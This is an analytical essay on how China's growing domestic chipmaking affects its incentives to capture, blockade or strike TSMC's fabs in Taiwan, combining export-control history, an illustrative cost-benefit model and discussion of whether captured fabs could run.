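# Chinese chip self-sufficiency and the unequal cost of losing TSMC

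## What does TSMC make, and why do both sides' AI plans depend on it?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Its factories, called fabs, make nearly all the processors that American companies use to train and run AI models. Most of these fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. Chinese AI developers relied on the same fabs until the United States began to cut them off in 2020. They now increasingly use chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei and made on the mainland by SMIC, China's largest foundry. If these chips can replace TSMC's, a war that stopped TSMC's fabs would hurt American AI development much more than Chinese AI development. China's reasons for seizing, sparing or wrecking the fabs would also change.

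TSMC dates from 1987, when Taiwan's government asked the engineer Morris Chang to plan a chip industry for the island. Chang saw little strength there in research, design or marketing, but some potential in manufacturing. At the time, a company that designed chips also had to build a fab, and the cost kept many designers from starting their own companies. TSMC removed that obstacle by operating as a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. Stratechery's *Chips and China*, a 2022 essay on the industry's history, gives the early example of Nvidia, which started in 1993 with $20 million and has never owned a fab.

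TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. Customers headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of revenue, and those headquartered in China for 9%. Under this split, a chip that Nvidia sells to a Chinese cloud company counts as North American revenue. High-performance computing, which includes chips for AI, PCs, servers and game consoles, accounted for 58% of revenue that year. By the third quarter of 2026, its share had risen to 68% (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*).

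*Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) estimates that Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's chips but has 90–92% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations rather than store data. Figures near 90% have circulated for years, and today's share may well be lower because Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also make chips in that class, and TSMC now makes some in Arizona. The share is still very high, and TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October earnings call.

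### One AI chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow because analysts still use it as a unit of measurement. Nvidia's engineers, mostly in California, designed it and sent TSMC the layout as data files.

TSMC makes the processor in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. The raw material is a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project one layer of the circuit onto it, etch away the exposed or unexposed parts and deposit new material, then repeat the process for the next layer. After some months, the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. An H100 die has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres, which is very large for a chip, so only about sixty fit on a wafer. Defects ruin some of them, and the share that works, called the yield,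 largely determines how many AI chips a fab can produce.

A processor this fast spends much of its time waiting for data. Designers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another. Wires run vertically through the silicon, so thousands of connections can carry data at once. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as memory suppliers. The first two are South Korean, and Micron is an American company with large memory plants in Taiwan.

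The processor and its memory then have to become one device. This step is advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version of it is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Machines set the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon whose only job is to carry the wiring between them. TSMC (2025) lists advanced packaging plants at Chiayi and Tainan, both in Taiwan. Packaging gets less attention than fabrication, but an H100 processor is useless without it, so a fab abroad only frees Nvidia from Taiwan if there is a packaging plant abroad as well. (TSMC's, in Arizona, is still under construction.)

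Taiwanese contract manufacturers with plants in several countries, such as Hon Hai and Wistron, do the final assembly and testing. The finished servers go to data centres, where their chips join the installed base, meaning the stock of chips already in use. If every fab in Taiwan stopped tomorrow, these chips would keep running until they failed or became obsolete.

Huawei's AI chip, the Ascend, goes through the same steps at different companies. Huawei, a phone and telecoms equipment maker in Shenzhen, designs the chip. SMIC, in Shanghai, now fabricates it, and Chinese firms package it. The main Chinese hope for memory is CXMT, a company in Hefei that makes ordinary memory chips and has been working towards HBM. None of these steps has to happen in Taiwan, though several depend on foreign machines.

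### Process nodes, lithography and the H100-equivalent

Chipmakers label each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres (nm), billionths of a metre. A smaller number means denser transistors, which allow more computing with the same area of silicon and the same electricity. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, and labels are not equivalent across companies. Intel's 10 nm, for example, was close to TSMC's 7 nm. TSMC counts 7 nm and below as advanced, and those nodes brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025. The H100 uses a version of its 5 nm technology. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Deutscher, 3 nm was TSMC's largest node, with 33% of sales, and 2 nm had reached 8%.

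Lithography, the step that prints the circuit with light, is the main limit on a chipmaker's progress down this ladder. The older method uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which is too coarse on its own to print features a few tens of nanometres apart. Engineers improved the resolution by filling the gap between lens and wafer with liquid, which is why the best DUV machines are called "immersion" machines. They then split one dense pattern into two or four sparser ones and printed them in turn. Each extra exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, takes more machine time and adds another opportunity for defects.

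Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can draw the same pattern in one pass, but it is very hard to produce. An EUV machine drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser. The second hit turns the tin into plasma, which gives off the light. A series of mirrors, smoother than any others in industrial use, then directs the light to the wafer. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells these machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell one to China. TSMC moved its most demanding layers to EUV with the 5 nm node in 2020.

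A chipmaker can produce fairly advanced chips without EUV. SMIC had made 7 nm chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines by 2022, though Stratechery judged that the yields were almost certainly poor. Intel had also tried to extend DUV, using four exposures per layer, but failed for years to ship its 10 nm chips because it could not get enough good ones from each wafer to earn a profit. Stratechery argued that a Chinese government buying chips for weapons need not care about profit. That helps less with AI, because a large data centre needs hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas a missile needs only a handful. Low yields therefore leave an AI developer with less computing power, even if the government covers the losses.

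To compare such different products, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's computing speed by the H100's. On paper, an H100 performs about 990 trillion calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. Nvidia's H20, which the company slowed down for sale in China, manages about 148 trillion and so counts as 0.15. This conversion measures supply reasonably well but usefulness only roughly, because it ignores memory speed, how well the software works, and how many chips can run together without breaking down. The H20, for example, moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed is often the bottleneck when a finished model answers users' questions, so for that work the H20 should count for a good deal more than 0.15.

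### How the United States cut China off from TSMC

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American parts and stopped its main business within weeks. It started again in July, after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine. Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry for decades, and now it had seen Washington halt a large Chinese company's business by cutting off its American suppliers.

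Commerce next restricted Huawei. The first rules, in May 2019, applied to American suppliers and left TSMC largely free to keep making Huawei's phone processors and early Ascend chips. In May 2020, Commerce closed that gap by claiming authority over chips that foreign fabs made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software, which every advanced fab needed. TSMC took no further orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and stopped shipping to it in September. That left Huawei with SMIC, whose access to American tools Commerce restricted that December.

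The October 2022 controls applied to China as a whole rather than only to named companies. They covered the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them, on the reasoning that a ban on chips alone would only speed up Chinese production. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, home to most of the important toolmakers outside the United States, added their own restrictions in 2023.

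Nvidia repeatedly redesigned its chips for China as the US tightened its export rules, according to the company's *2026 Annual Report*. In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia it would need licences to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, in China. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips with slower connections to other chips. In October 2023, the government changed its thresholds to cover those too, and Nvidia produced the H20, which had far less raw computing speed but fast memory. In December 2024, the government restricted sales of HBM to China. In April 2025, it required a licence for the H20 based on the chip's memory and connection speed, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. Licences arrived in August, but the company earned only about $60 million from H20 sales under them.

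By then Nvidia faced obstacles from China as well as the United States. Nvidia reports that the Chinese government has discouraged customers from buying its data-centre chips and steered them to domestic suppliers. At the end of its financial year in January 2026, the company described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for those chips.

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend processors, more than four years after the rule that should have prevented this. By then, TSMC had stopped supplying the Chinese customer it suspected of passing such dies to Huawei. China's effort to do without TSMC therefore relied partly on TSMC-made dies for several years, and output figures for Ascend chips from that period overstate what SMIC could make by itself.

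### The silicon shield

Well before this, people in Taiwan had begun to hope that the island's factories might protect it. The phrase "silicon shield" comes from Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong who had edited an electronics trade magazine. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) was referring to a broader industry than TSMC. Taiwan was then the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware, and companies such as Dell, IBM and Cisco could not fill their orders without it.

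Addison argued that the United States would probably fight for Taiwan to protect its supply of electronics, much as, in Addison's reading, it had fought Iraq in 1991 to protect the supply of Kuwaiti oil. Addison called American action "highly probable" in 2000 and, in a longer version for the Taipei Times (2001), "certain". That certainty was never warranted, because Washington has deliberately left open whether it would fight. Washington's interest in keeping Taiwan out of Communist hands is also much older than the chip industry. A critic in the Taipei Times (2025) traces it to 1945 and calls the shield a myth for that reason. The objection shows that chips are not the original motive for American support, though they could still add to it.

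The other claim was that China would hold back because an attack would hurt it too much. The current version is that China itself needs Taiwan's chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made this case in August 2022, saying that an invasion would leave the fabs "non-operable" and bring economic turmoil to both sides (Taipei Times, 2022). Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, wrote in Asia Times in late 2025 that Taiwan supplies about a third of China's chips.

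In 2000, when China bought far fewer advanced chips, Addison's original argument hardly mentioned its needs. Addison argued that the damage would fall on American, Japanese and European companies, and that China would hesitate because of the worldwide disruption and the likely American response. Every chip that SMIC makes in place of one from TSMC weakens Liu's argument a little. It doesn't affect Addison's, which depends on how much the rest of the world needs Taiwan, and America's AI companies need it more each year. New fabs in Arizona weaken Addison's argument but not Liu's, because they reduce the American stake in the island without changing China's need for its chips.

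## How could making its own chips change what China gains and loses by attacking Taiwan?

If China can make its own chips, it loses less when TSMC's fabs stop, which makes an attack on Taiwan more attractive. But it also gains less by owning those fabs, so chip self-sufficiency could raise or lower the danger to Taiwan. Warnings about that danger mostly focus on China's smaller losses. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and lived in Taipei for most of two decades, has been giving such warnings for longer than most.

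### Thompson's argument

In 2018 Thompson predicted that the ban on supplying ZTE would push China into making the precise, low-volume components it had found cheaper to import. Two years later, in Stratechery's *Chips and Geopolitics*, Thompson pointed out that TSMC's fabs were within easy reach of Chinese missiles, while SMIC, then just starting on 14 nm chips, was on its way to giving China a supplier of its own. When Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Thompson argued that China and the United States both had a reason to avoid war, because both needed TSMC and a war would wreck at least part of it, and that cutting China off weakened China's reason.

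After the export controls of October 2022, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that China had left TSMC intact because it needed the best chips, and asked, without them, "what use is TSMC to China?" Thompson also worried about older chips, which are used in cars and fridges. Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC at the leading edge, but American companies had sold or converted most of their older fabs. In 2019 the United States had 9% of the market for chips above 45 nm and 6% of the market for chips between 28 and 45 nm, while China had 23% and 19%, and its shares were growing. Losing TSMC would therefore leave the United States short of basic chips as well as advanced ones. Thompson still doubted that war would come, because it would ruin two economies that depended on each other.

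Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025) contrasts China, which was learning to manage with SMIC, Huawei's Ascend chips and very efficient models, with an American AI industry that relied on TSMC for everything, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Thompson also argued that China had benefited from waiting because its relative strength grew every year. Waiting would no longer benefit China if the United States was about to build AI that mattered in war and China could not.

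A year later, Thompson extended this argument in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, writing that American AI depends on fabs that Chinese missiles can destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, Thompson argued, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. Thompson repeated the point in a16z's March 2026 podcast interview, *Ben Thompson*, adding that bombing the fabs would make sense "even with all the costs". Thompson therefore wants Washington to let Chinese companies use TSMC again.

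The older argument assumes that China can cope without TSMC, while the newer one assumes that China is so far behind in AI that it feels it has to act. Better Chinese chips therefore strengthen the older argument and weaken the newer one. Both can hold at once if China makes enough chips for its factories and armed forces but too few to keep up with American AI. China could plausibly stay in that position for years.

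### The claim that the West would lose more

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that an invasion of Taiwan would set back Western AI far more than Chinese AI. Their reasons are that high-end AI chips come only from Taiwan, and that China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the United States set aside for chipmaking in the entire 2022 CHIPS Act, about $50 billion. They add that an invasion could reverse the West's lead in AI chips and give China a decisive advantage in AI.

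Losing TSMC would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, because American developers get nearly all their new chips from Taiwan and Chinese developers can legally get very few. But much of this gap exists because the United States has already restricted China's access to those chips, so the gap is weak evidence of how good China's own chip factories are.

The idea of a reversal needs much more evidence. The West would start with a much larger installed base, and Chinese fabs would have to make up the whole difference before the West rebuilt its supply. Annual spending is a poor guide to whether they could, because nobody will sell them EUV machines.

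An unequal loss also doesn't amount to a motive. If a fire would cost one shopkeeper $10,000 and a competitor $50,000, the first shopkeeper still has no reason to start it unless the competitor's loss is worth something to them. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason why it might be, though in their chapter on deterrence rather than their pages on Taiwan. They argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, and that each will sabotage a rival's project if it looks close to dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their list of covert methods includes tampering with chip fabs, hacking and planting insiders. Most of these methods would harm China far less than a war over Taiwan, so even a strong wish to slow American AI needn't lead to war.

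### A simple model

A formula helps to keep these considerations apart:

China's net gain from attacking = P + c × V − L − W + r × R

- P is the political value to China's leaders of bringing Taiwan under their control, after allowing for the chance that they fail.
- c is the chance of capturing fabs that still work, or that China could restart.
- V is the value of working fabs to China.
- L is what China loses if Taiwan's fabs stop, in other words its destruction cost.
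- W covers all the other costs of war, including casualties, sanctions, lost trade and the risk of fighting the United States.
- R is the damage to rivals' AI.
- r is the weight that China gives to that damage. At zero China doesn't care, and at one it values a unit of its rivals' loss as highly as a unit of its own gain.

Every term is Chinese leaders' own estimate, which may be wrong. The formula also requires all the amounts to be in the same units, which is a very strong assumption when one of them is the value of national reunification. It can subtract L in full because V includes the supply that China would get back by restarting the fabs.

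The capture motive is c × V and the spoiler motive is r × R. The silicon shield has two parts. L is China's own need for Taiwanese chips, and W is the risk that America enters the war because it needs them too. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, a paper from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, divides the shield the same way.

Export controls and Chinese fabs have different effects in this model. A ban on sales to China lowers L, because China can't lose a supply that it doesn't receive. It probably also raises V, because capturing TSMC becomes the only way to get the best chips. Both changes make an attack more attractive. Domestic production lowers L too, but it also lowers V, which makes an attack less attractive. Thompson's question about what use TSMC is to China is therefore a better argument against the controls than against SMIC's progress, although it leaves out the controls' effect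 on V.

The effect also depends on which chips China can make for itself. In September 2026 Taiwan's Liberty Times reported an argument from The National Interest, an American foreign-policy magazine, that China can weaken the shield without catching up with TSMC, as long as it stops needing Taiwan. Most cars and household appliances use chips of around 28 nm, and China may have more than 30% of world capacity for these by 2030. Self-sufficiency in such chips lowers L a lot but V very little, because the fabs worth capturing are the ones that make what China can't. Progress in AI chips would lower V.

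L also depends on what Chinese fabs could make after an attack. If SMIC needs foreign spare parts and chemicals, and sanctions cut off the supply, an estimate of L based on SMIC's peacetime production will be too low.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and show only how the terms interact. Suppose that working Taiwanese fabs are worth 100 to China today and that losing their output would cost it 30. After ten years of investment at home, V has fallen to 40 and L to 10. With everything else unchanged, the effect depends on c:

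| Chance of capturing working fabs (c) | c × V − L before | c × V − L after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −10 | +20 |
| 0.1 | −20 | −6 | +14 |
| One third | +3.3 | +3.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +20 | +10 | −10 |

Self-sufficiency makes an attack more attractive if China's probability of capture is below one third, and less attractive if it is above. This threshold is the fall in L divided by the fall in V, here 20/60. If China became self-sufficient only in older chips, L might still fall by 20 while V fell by just 10. The threshold would then be 2, and because a probability can't exceed 1, self-sufficiency would make an attack more attractive whatever the probability of capture.

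Thompson's warnings assume that c is close to zero, because fabs "don't do well in wars". If so, Thompson can safely ignore V. Someone who thinks China could take the fabs intact should draw the opposite conclusion from the same Chinese progress. Doomberg's *Flipping the Script*, an issue of an investment newsletter, predicts that China will no longer need TSMC by the time it moves on Taiwan. It also calls the move inevitable, which makes sense only if China's aim was never to capture TSMC.

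The war's other gains and losses also count. If P is 300, W is 500, c is 0.1 and r is zero for now, China's net gain from attacking is −220 before it builds up its chip industry and −206 afterwards. No sensible leader would start a war over a change of 14. It could change the decision only if the other terms, P − W + r × R, already came to between 6 and 20. Below that range, China stays at peace with or without the buildup, and above it, China attacks in both cases.

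Nobody outside Beijing knows what that sum is. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere in a 200-point range that included this 14-point band, the chance that chip self-sufficiency decided whether China attacked would be 7%. That is small, but not negligible when the outcome is a war between nuclear powers. The chance would be lower if the range were wider.

P and W are probably much larger than the chip terms. In 2024, Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, called the silicon shield a weak deterrent because Beijing may accept "enormous economic costs" if it would otherwise lose the chance of reunification. On that view, P rises sharply when China seems about to lose Taiwan permanently, so a declaration of independence could immediately raise P by more than SMIC lowers L over a decade.

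### The rivals' loss

Thompson's newer argument and any motive based on the unequal harm from losing TSMC both depend on r × R. Self-sufficiency doesn't directly change R, which depends on how many of its chips the United States gets from Taiwan. But self-sufficiency may well lower r, because China has less to fear from American AI if it is less far behind.

In the same example, if R is 80 and r falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as China catches up, the spoiler motive drops from 40 to 24. That fall of 16 slightly more than cancels the rise of 14 from V and L, so Chinese progress would leave Taiwan a little safer. If the American AI industry grew meanwhile, and R rose to 120, the spoiler motive would end at 36, only 4 below where it started, and the overall change would again favour an attack, by 10. Small, reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse the answer.

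The value of r depends on what China's leaders believe about AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that fear of falling permanently behind could push Beijing to disrupt American progress, and that it might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to both achieve reunification and level the AI contest. They still consider politics the main factor. They note that nobody can tell whether Xi Jinping, China's leader, expects human-level AI soon, and that Beijing may regard American excitement about AI as hype and prefer to use AI in robots and other applications. In that case r could be close to zero, and the size of R would make no difference.

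R also affects W. If losing Taiwan would cripple the American AI industry, the United States has more reason to fight for it, and China should expect to lose more in a war. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) is hopeful about this effect, arguing that closer cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by deepening the American interest in Taiwan's security. With r at 0.3, the rise in R from 80 to 120 adds 12 to China's gain from an attack. If China would lose 400 from American intervention, a rise of only three percentage points in the likelihood of intervention cancels that gain. Defense Priorities is less hopeful, arguing that a great-power war would harm the United States far more than a cut in its chip supply. An American president who agreed would not fight for chips, and W would barely change.

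The formula compares attacking with not attacking at one moment, but China's leaders can also wait. Growing output at SMIC is a reason to wait, because L will be lower next year, but new fabs in Arizona are a reason to hurry, because R will be lower too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick emphasize the reason to hurry. They think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and that China benefits less from cutting the United States off after that. For a leader who puts no weight on American AI, only the growth at SMIC matters, and it favors waiting.

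### Invasion, blockade and strikes

An "attack" could be at least three different operations. In an invasion, Chinese troops land and try to take the island. A blockade stops ships and aircraft until Taiwan's government gives in. Strikes destroy the fabs from a distance and leave Taiwan's government in place.

An invasion has the largest P and almost certainly the largest W. It also puts soldiers and explosives near the fabs, so c is probably low, though c also depends on what the fabs' owners and engineers do.

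A blockade might leave TSMC's buildings undamaged. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* imagines Beijing surrounding Taiwan and then offering to buy 51% of TSMC through China's sovereign wealth fund, after the crisis has cut the company's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. If TSMC and Taipei accept, China promises to protect traffic to and from the island. If they refuse, the "exercises" may go on for months. W could also be lower, because firing the first shot at a blockade would be a harder decision for the United States than helping to repel an invasion. But even if China owned a majority of the shares, the fabs would still need parts from foreign suppliers and engineers willing to come to work.

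In a blockade, L and R both depend on how long the blockade lasts. Undamaged fabs can restart once materials and power return, so both sides lose months of output rather than years. A blockade is therefore a weak way to hold back American AI unless China can sustain it. China could also lift a blockade as part of an agreement, but it couldn't undo the destruction of a fab that way.

Strikes set c to zero and make L and R large and lasting. On their own, they gain China no territory, and they might reduce P by making Taiwanese voters and foreign governments more hostile to unification.

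Self-sufficiency affects each operation differently. The next table uses the invented values of V again and assumes that a blockade costs China half as much lost output as the other two:

| Operation | c | L before and after | c × V − L before | c × V − L after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 0.1 | 30, 10 | −20 | −6 | +14 |
| Blockade | 0.4 | 15, 5 | +25 | +11 | −14 |
| Strikes | 0 | 30, 10 | −30 | −10 | +20 |

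As China's own chip industry grows, China gains less from taking over TSMC by force and loses less if the company is destroyed. Counting only the chip terms, a blockade is still the better option for China, but its lead over strikes shrinks from 55 to 21. Chinese progress could therefore affect the kind of attack more than whether one happens, because China would have less reason to avoid damaging the fabs.

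Thompson has strikes in mind in *TSMC Risk*. Strikes would bring China neither P nor captured fabs, so the spoiler motive alone would have to outweigh W and L. Suppose that W is only 200, because China lands no troops, and that L has already fallen to 10. With R at 120, r would have to exceed 1.75, about six times the 0.3 used earlier. China's leaders would have to value each unit of damage to American AI at nearly twice a unit of benefit to themselves. An ordinary American lead of several months would not push r that high, but Thompson's condition, an American monopoly on AI that decides wars, might, because a government that expects permanent subjection will accept almost any loss to prevent it.

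## Could China capture Taiwan's fabs and run them?

The examples so far used invented values for c, the chance that China captures fabs it can use. These were 0.1 for an invasion and 0.4 for a blockade. A better estimate has to start with what a fab uses up in an ordinary month, because an occupier would have to supply all of it.

### What a captured fab would need

According to Intel figures cited in LaPedus's *Q1 '25 Equipment Earnings*, a typical advanced fab may contain 1,200 machines costing millions of dollars each and another 1,500 utility tools. A wafer for an advanced logic chip goes through 1,000 or more steps on these machines, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Fabs Worry About Tool Parts*, so small faults add up quickly. If each of 1,000 steps independently ruins one die in 10,000, about 90% of the dies survive, but if each step ruins one in 1,000, only about 37% do.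 A captured fab could therefore have every machine running and still produce very few good chips.

The EUV machines would be the hardest to keep running. TSMC has bought more of them than any other chipmaker, at over €200 million each, and they need constant servicing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, according to the Taipei Times version of the story, but they didn't say how quickly. TSMC's own engineers can do some of the routine maintenance under a joint service contract, so an occupier with their cooperation could do part of the work. China could also strip some machines to repair others, which would keep the remaining ones running longer but reduce output. But the same parts wear out in every machine, and only ASML and its suppliers make them.

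For the other machines, a fab depends on a few foreign companies. TrendForce reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML together have about 70% of the world equipment market. Applied Materials (2019) advertised that its service contracts delivered spare parts in hours instead of days or weeks, and a fab with such a contract has less reason to keep a large stock of its own. Replacement machines are slow to arrive even for customers in good standing, and by August 2026 delivery times for ordinary etching and deposition tools had doubled to 12 months.

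The best evidence on how long these machines last without support comes from a debate about fabs on the mainland. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their toolmakers from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs, which American toolmakers are already barred from doing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect all these machines to be inoperable within a year of losing service. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and would stay when their employers left, unauthorised vendors sell many of the parts, and Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require. But it says that losing ASML's lithography machines might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

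Some of this would carry over to Taiwan, where many local service engineers would remain after an invasion. But mainland vendors have had years to learn how to supply parts for DUV machines that Chinese fabs own, and no Chinese fab has ever bought an EUV machine. A year is therefore probably too generous for TSMC's most advanced production lines.

Chemicals would run out before most machines failed. Photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, comes from a handful of mostly Japanese suppliers. It degrades in storage, usually within about a year, so a fab can't stockpile several years' supply. Production would probably stop within months of the last shipment.

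Losing American design software would have a slower effect and would hurt new designs more than existing ones. For every chip it currently makes, TSMC already has the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. An occupier could keep printing Nvidia's processors without Nvidia's permission until the masks wore out, though it would need a source of high-bandwidth memory to make them useful. Losing the software that runs and diagnoses the machines would be a more urgent problem, because that also comes from the toolmakers.

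A fab also needs electricity, water, and packaging plants that can take its wafers. A Taiwan News column points out that after an invasion these and the ports would have to recover before the fabs could restart, and that dust from the fighting could ruin a clean room. Many of the engineers would have fled or died. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had published a proposal to fly the best ones out if war looked likely. Those who stayed could defeat the occupier without sabotaging anything, since in the yield example a little carelessness at each step is enough to lose more than half the output.

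### Has ASML got a kill switch?

Bloomberg's sources also said that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut down its EUV machines remotely. The Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion to judge the risk. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. When The Register asked ASML about a kill switch, the company again declined and confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

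Neither ASML nor TSMC has publicly confirmed that it can disable the fabs' chipmaking machines remotely. When Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned about an invasion in 2022, he explained that the fabs depend on a constant connection to foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts and diagnostic software, though people often read his warning as a hint at a hidden switch.

A remote switch would add less to this than the headlines suggested. Chinese troops could cut a fab's outside connections, so ASML would need to act before they did. If it succeeded, the machines it disabled would have failed anyway for lack of parts, so China's main loss would be the chips it could have made from the stocks on site, a few months' worth at most. Taiwanese or American forces might also wreck the fabs on purpose, which would achieve the same thing more reliably.

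### The hollow prize

The think tank Defense Priorities doubts that Taiwan's chips either deter China from attacking or tempt it to. In its paper *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, McCallion (2022) argues that the fabs would be a "hollow prize". Fighting would probably damage them, and China would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers in an industry that was already short of skilled people. Even if China captured everything intact, the United States and its allies could halt production by withholding supplies. ASML is the best-known bottleneck, but McCallion cites an industry report that counts at least 50, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. A fab that kept running would still soon fall behind its competitors because it couldn't buy new equipment.

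McCallion also quotes a 2021 report to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission expected an uncontrolled shutdown, such as a sudden loss of power, to damage equipment that would take months or years to repair or replace. An invasion could therefore put a fab out of action for a long time without hitting it.

There is some evidence that people in China have considered capturing TSMC. In June 2022 a Chinese economist said that "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But a captured TSMC would be least able to run under such sanctions, because they would cut it off from its suppliers. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, worried in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind. Much of that loss would happen even if China couldn't operate the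 fabs. That part of the loss is relevant to the spoiler motive, and McCallion's argument doesn't address it.

Events since 2022 have mostly supported McCallion's argument about the suppliers. The Dutch and Japanese governments joined the equipment controls in 2023, in peacetime and at a cost to their own companies, so they would very likely go further in a war. The argument is weaker over longer periods. The commission claimed only that China would lack the means to run the fabs "in the immediate term", and a government that plans decades ahead might accept a long wait.

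It also assigns no value to a stopped fab, which would still contain EUV machines that Chinese engineers could take apart and records of how TSMC sets up each step. If S is this salvage value, the capture motive becomes c × V + (1 − c) × S. S is probably much smaller than V, since China can already get some of the same knowledge by hiring TSMC's engineers. McCallion takes that hiring, and China's spending on self-sufficiency, as signs that Beijing isn't planning to get its chips by conquest.

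For an invasion, it seems generous to give China a 50% chance that most of the equipment survives, a 50% chance that enough engineers stay and work properly, and a 20% chance that it finds the parts and chemicals. Multiplying these gives c = 0.05, half the earlier figure. With V at 100, the capture motive is worth 5, compared with a political value of 300 and other war costs of 500 in the same example.

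The three chances aren't independent. If Taiwan surrendered within days, the fabs would be in better condition, more engineers would stay, and foreign governments might find it harder to agree on sanctions. The average chance is therefore higher than the 0.05 that multiplying them gives, and most of the motive to capture the fabs depends on the hope of a quick surrender. But Chinese leaders who expected one would have a strong reason to attack even if Taiwan made no chips. The Taiwan News column likewise ranks the fabs well below the Communist Party's hold on power, access to the Pacific for China's navy, and unification itself.

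### Taking control without an invasion

McCallion's argument mostly concerns a war. In Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson's Baker Institute scenario, China instead uses military pressure to buy 51% of TSMC without sending soldiers into the fabs. To keep the company running throughout the takeover, Xi Jinping personally calls its main suppliers and customers and promises that their shipments are safe, along with the coal and gas for the power plants that serve the fabs.

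This avoids the damage and most of the staff departures, but China would still need ASML and the Japanese chemical companies. Collins and Erickson think these suppliers might well keep selling to it. They obey American restrictions today because they would rather lose the Chinese market than anger Washington, but they might judge differently if the United States had just failed to keep Taiwan's sea lanes open. American customers would also lobby to keep the supplies flowing, because China could keep selling them chips. Collins and Erickson compare this with Russian oil, which Western governments avoided sanctioning severely for fear of the cost at home. They consider TSMC several times more important than that oil to American businesses and consumers.

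That comparison has become stronger since it was published in 2023. If the US government cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC, it would stop the supply of nearly all its own AI chips, so that threat is less believable than a threat to cut off a fab that sells only to China. But a Chinese-owned TSMC could decide which American companies got chips, and could refuse to build more fabs abroad. Washington might prefer a few terrible years to that kind of permanent dependence. It could also compromise by servicing the existing machines while refusing to sell new ones, which would leave TSMC running but slowly falling behind.

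Buying control of TSMC would be difficult. In 2023, American holders had 41% of the TSMC shares that trade in Taipei and 68% of the certificates that trade in New York, while Chinese institutions held almost none. Collins and Erickson suggest further obstacles. Taiwan's government could give itself a "golden share" with a veto over any takeover, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. TSMC could grant employees stock that becomes void if a Chinese buyer takes control, so they would lose money by cooperating. American courts and regulators could freeze sales made under military pressure. These obstacles would all hinder a hostile buyer in ordinary times, but they would matter much less if Taipei gave in politically, because a government under Beijing's control could rewrite the law or nationalise the company.

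Even if China captured the fabs, staffing them would be a problem. Many of TSMC's executives are American citizens or have children who are, and they would know that prominent Chinese businesspeople have abruptly vanished from public life. Engineers could refuse to work, or work without the care the process requires.
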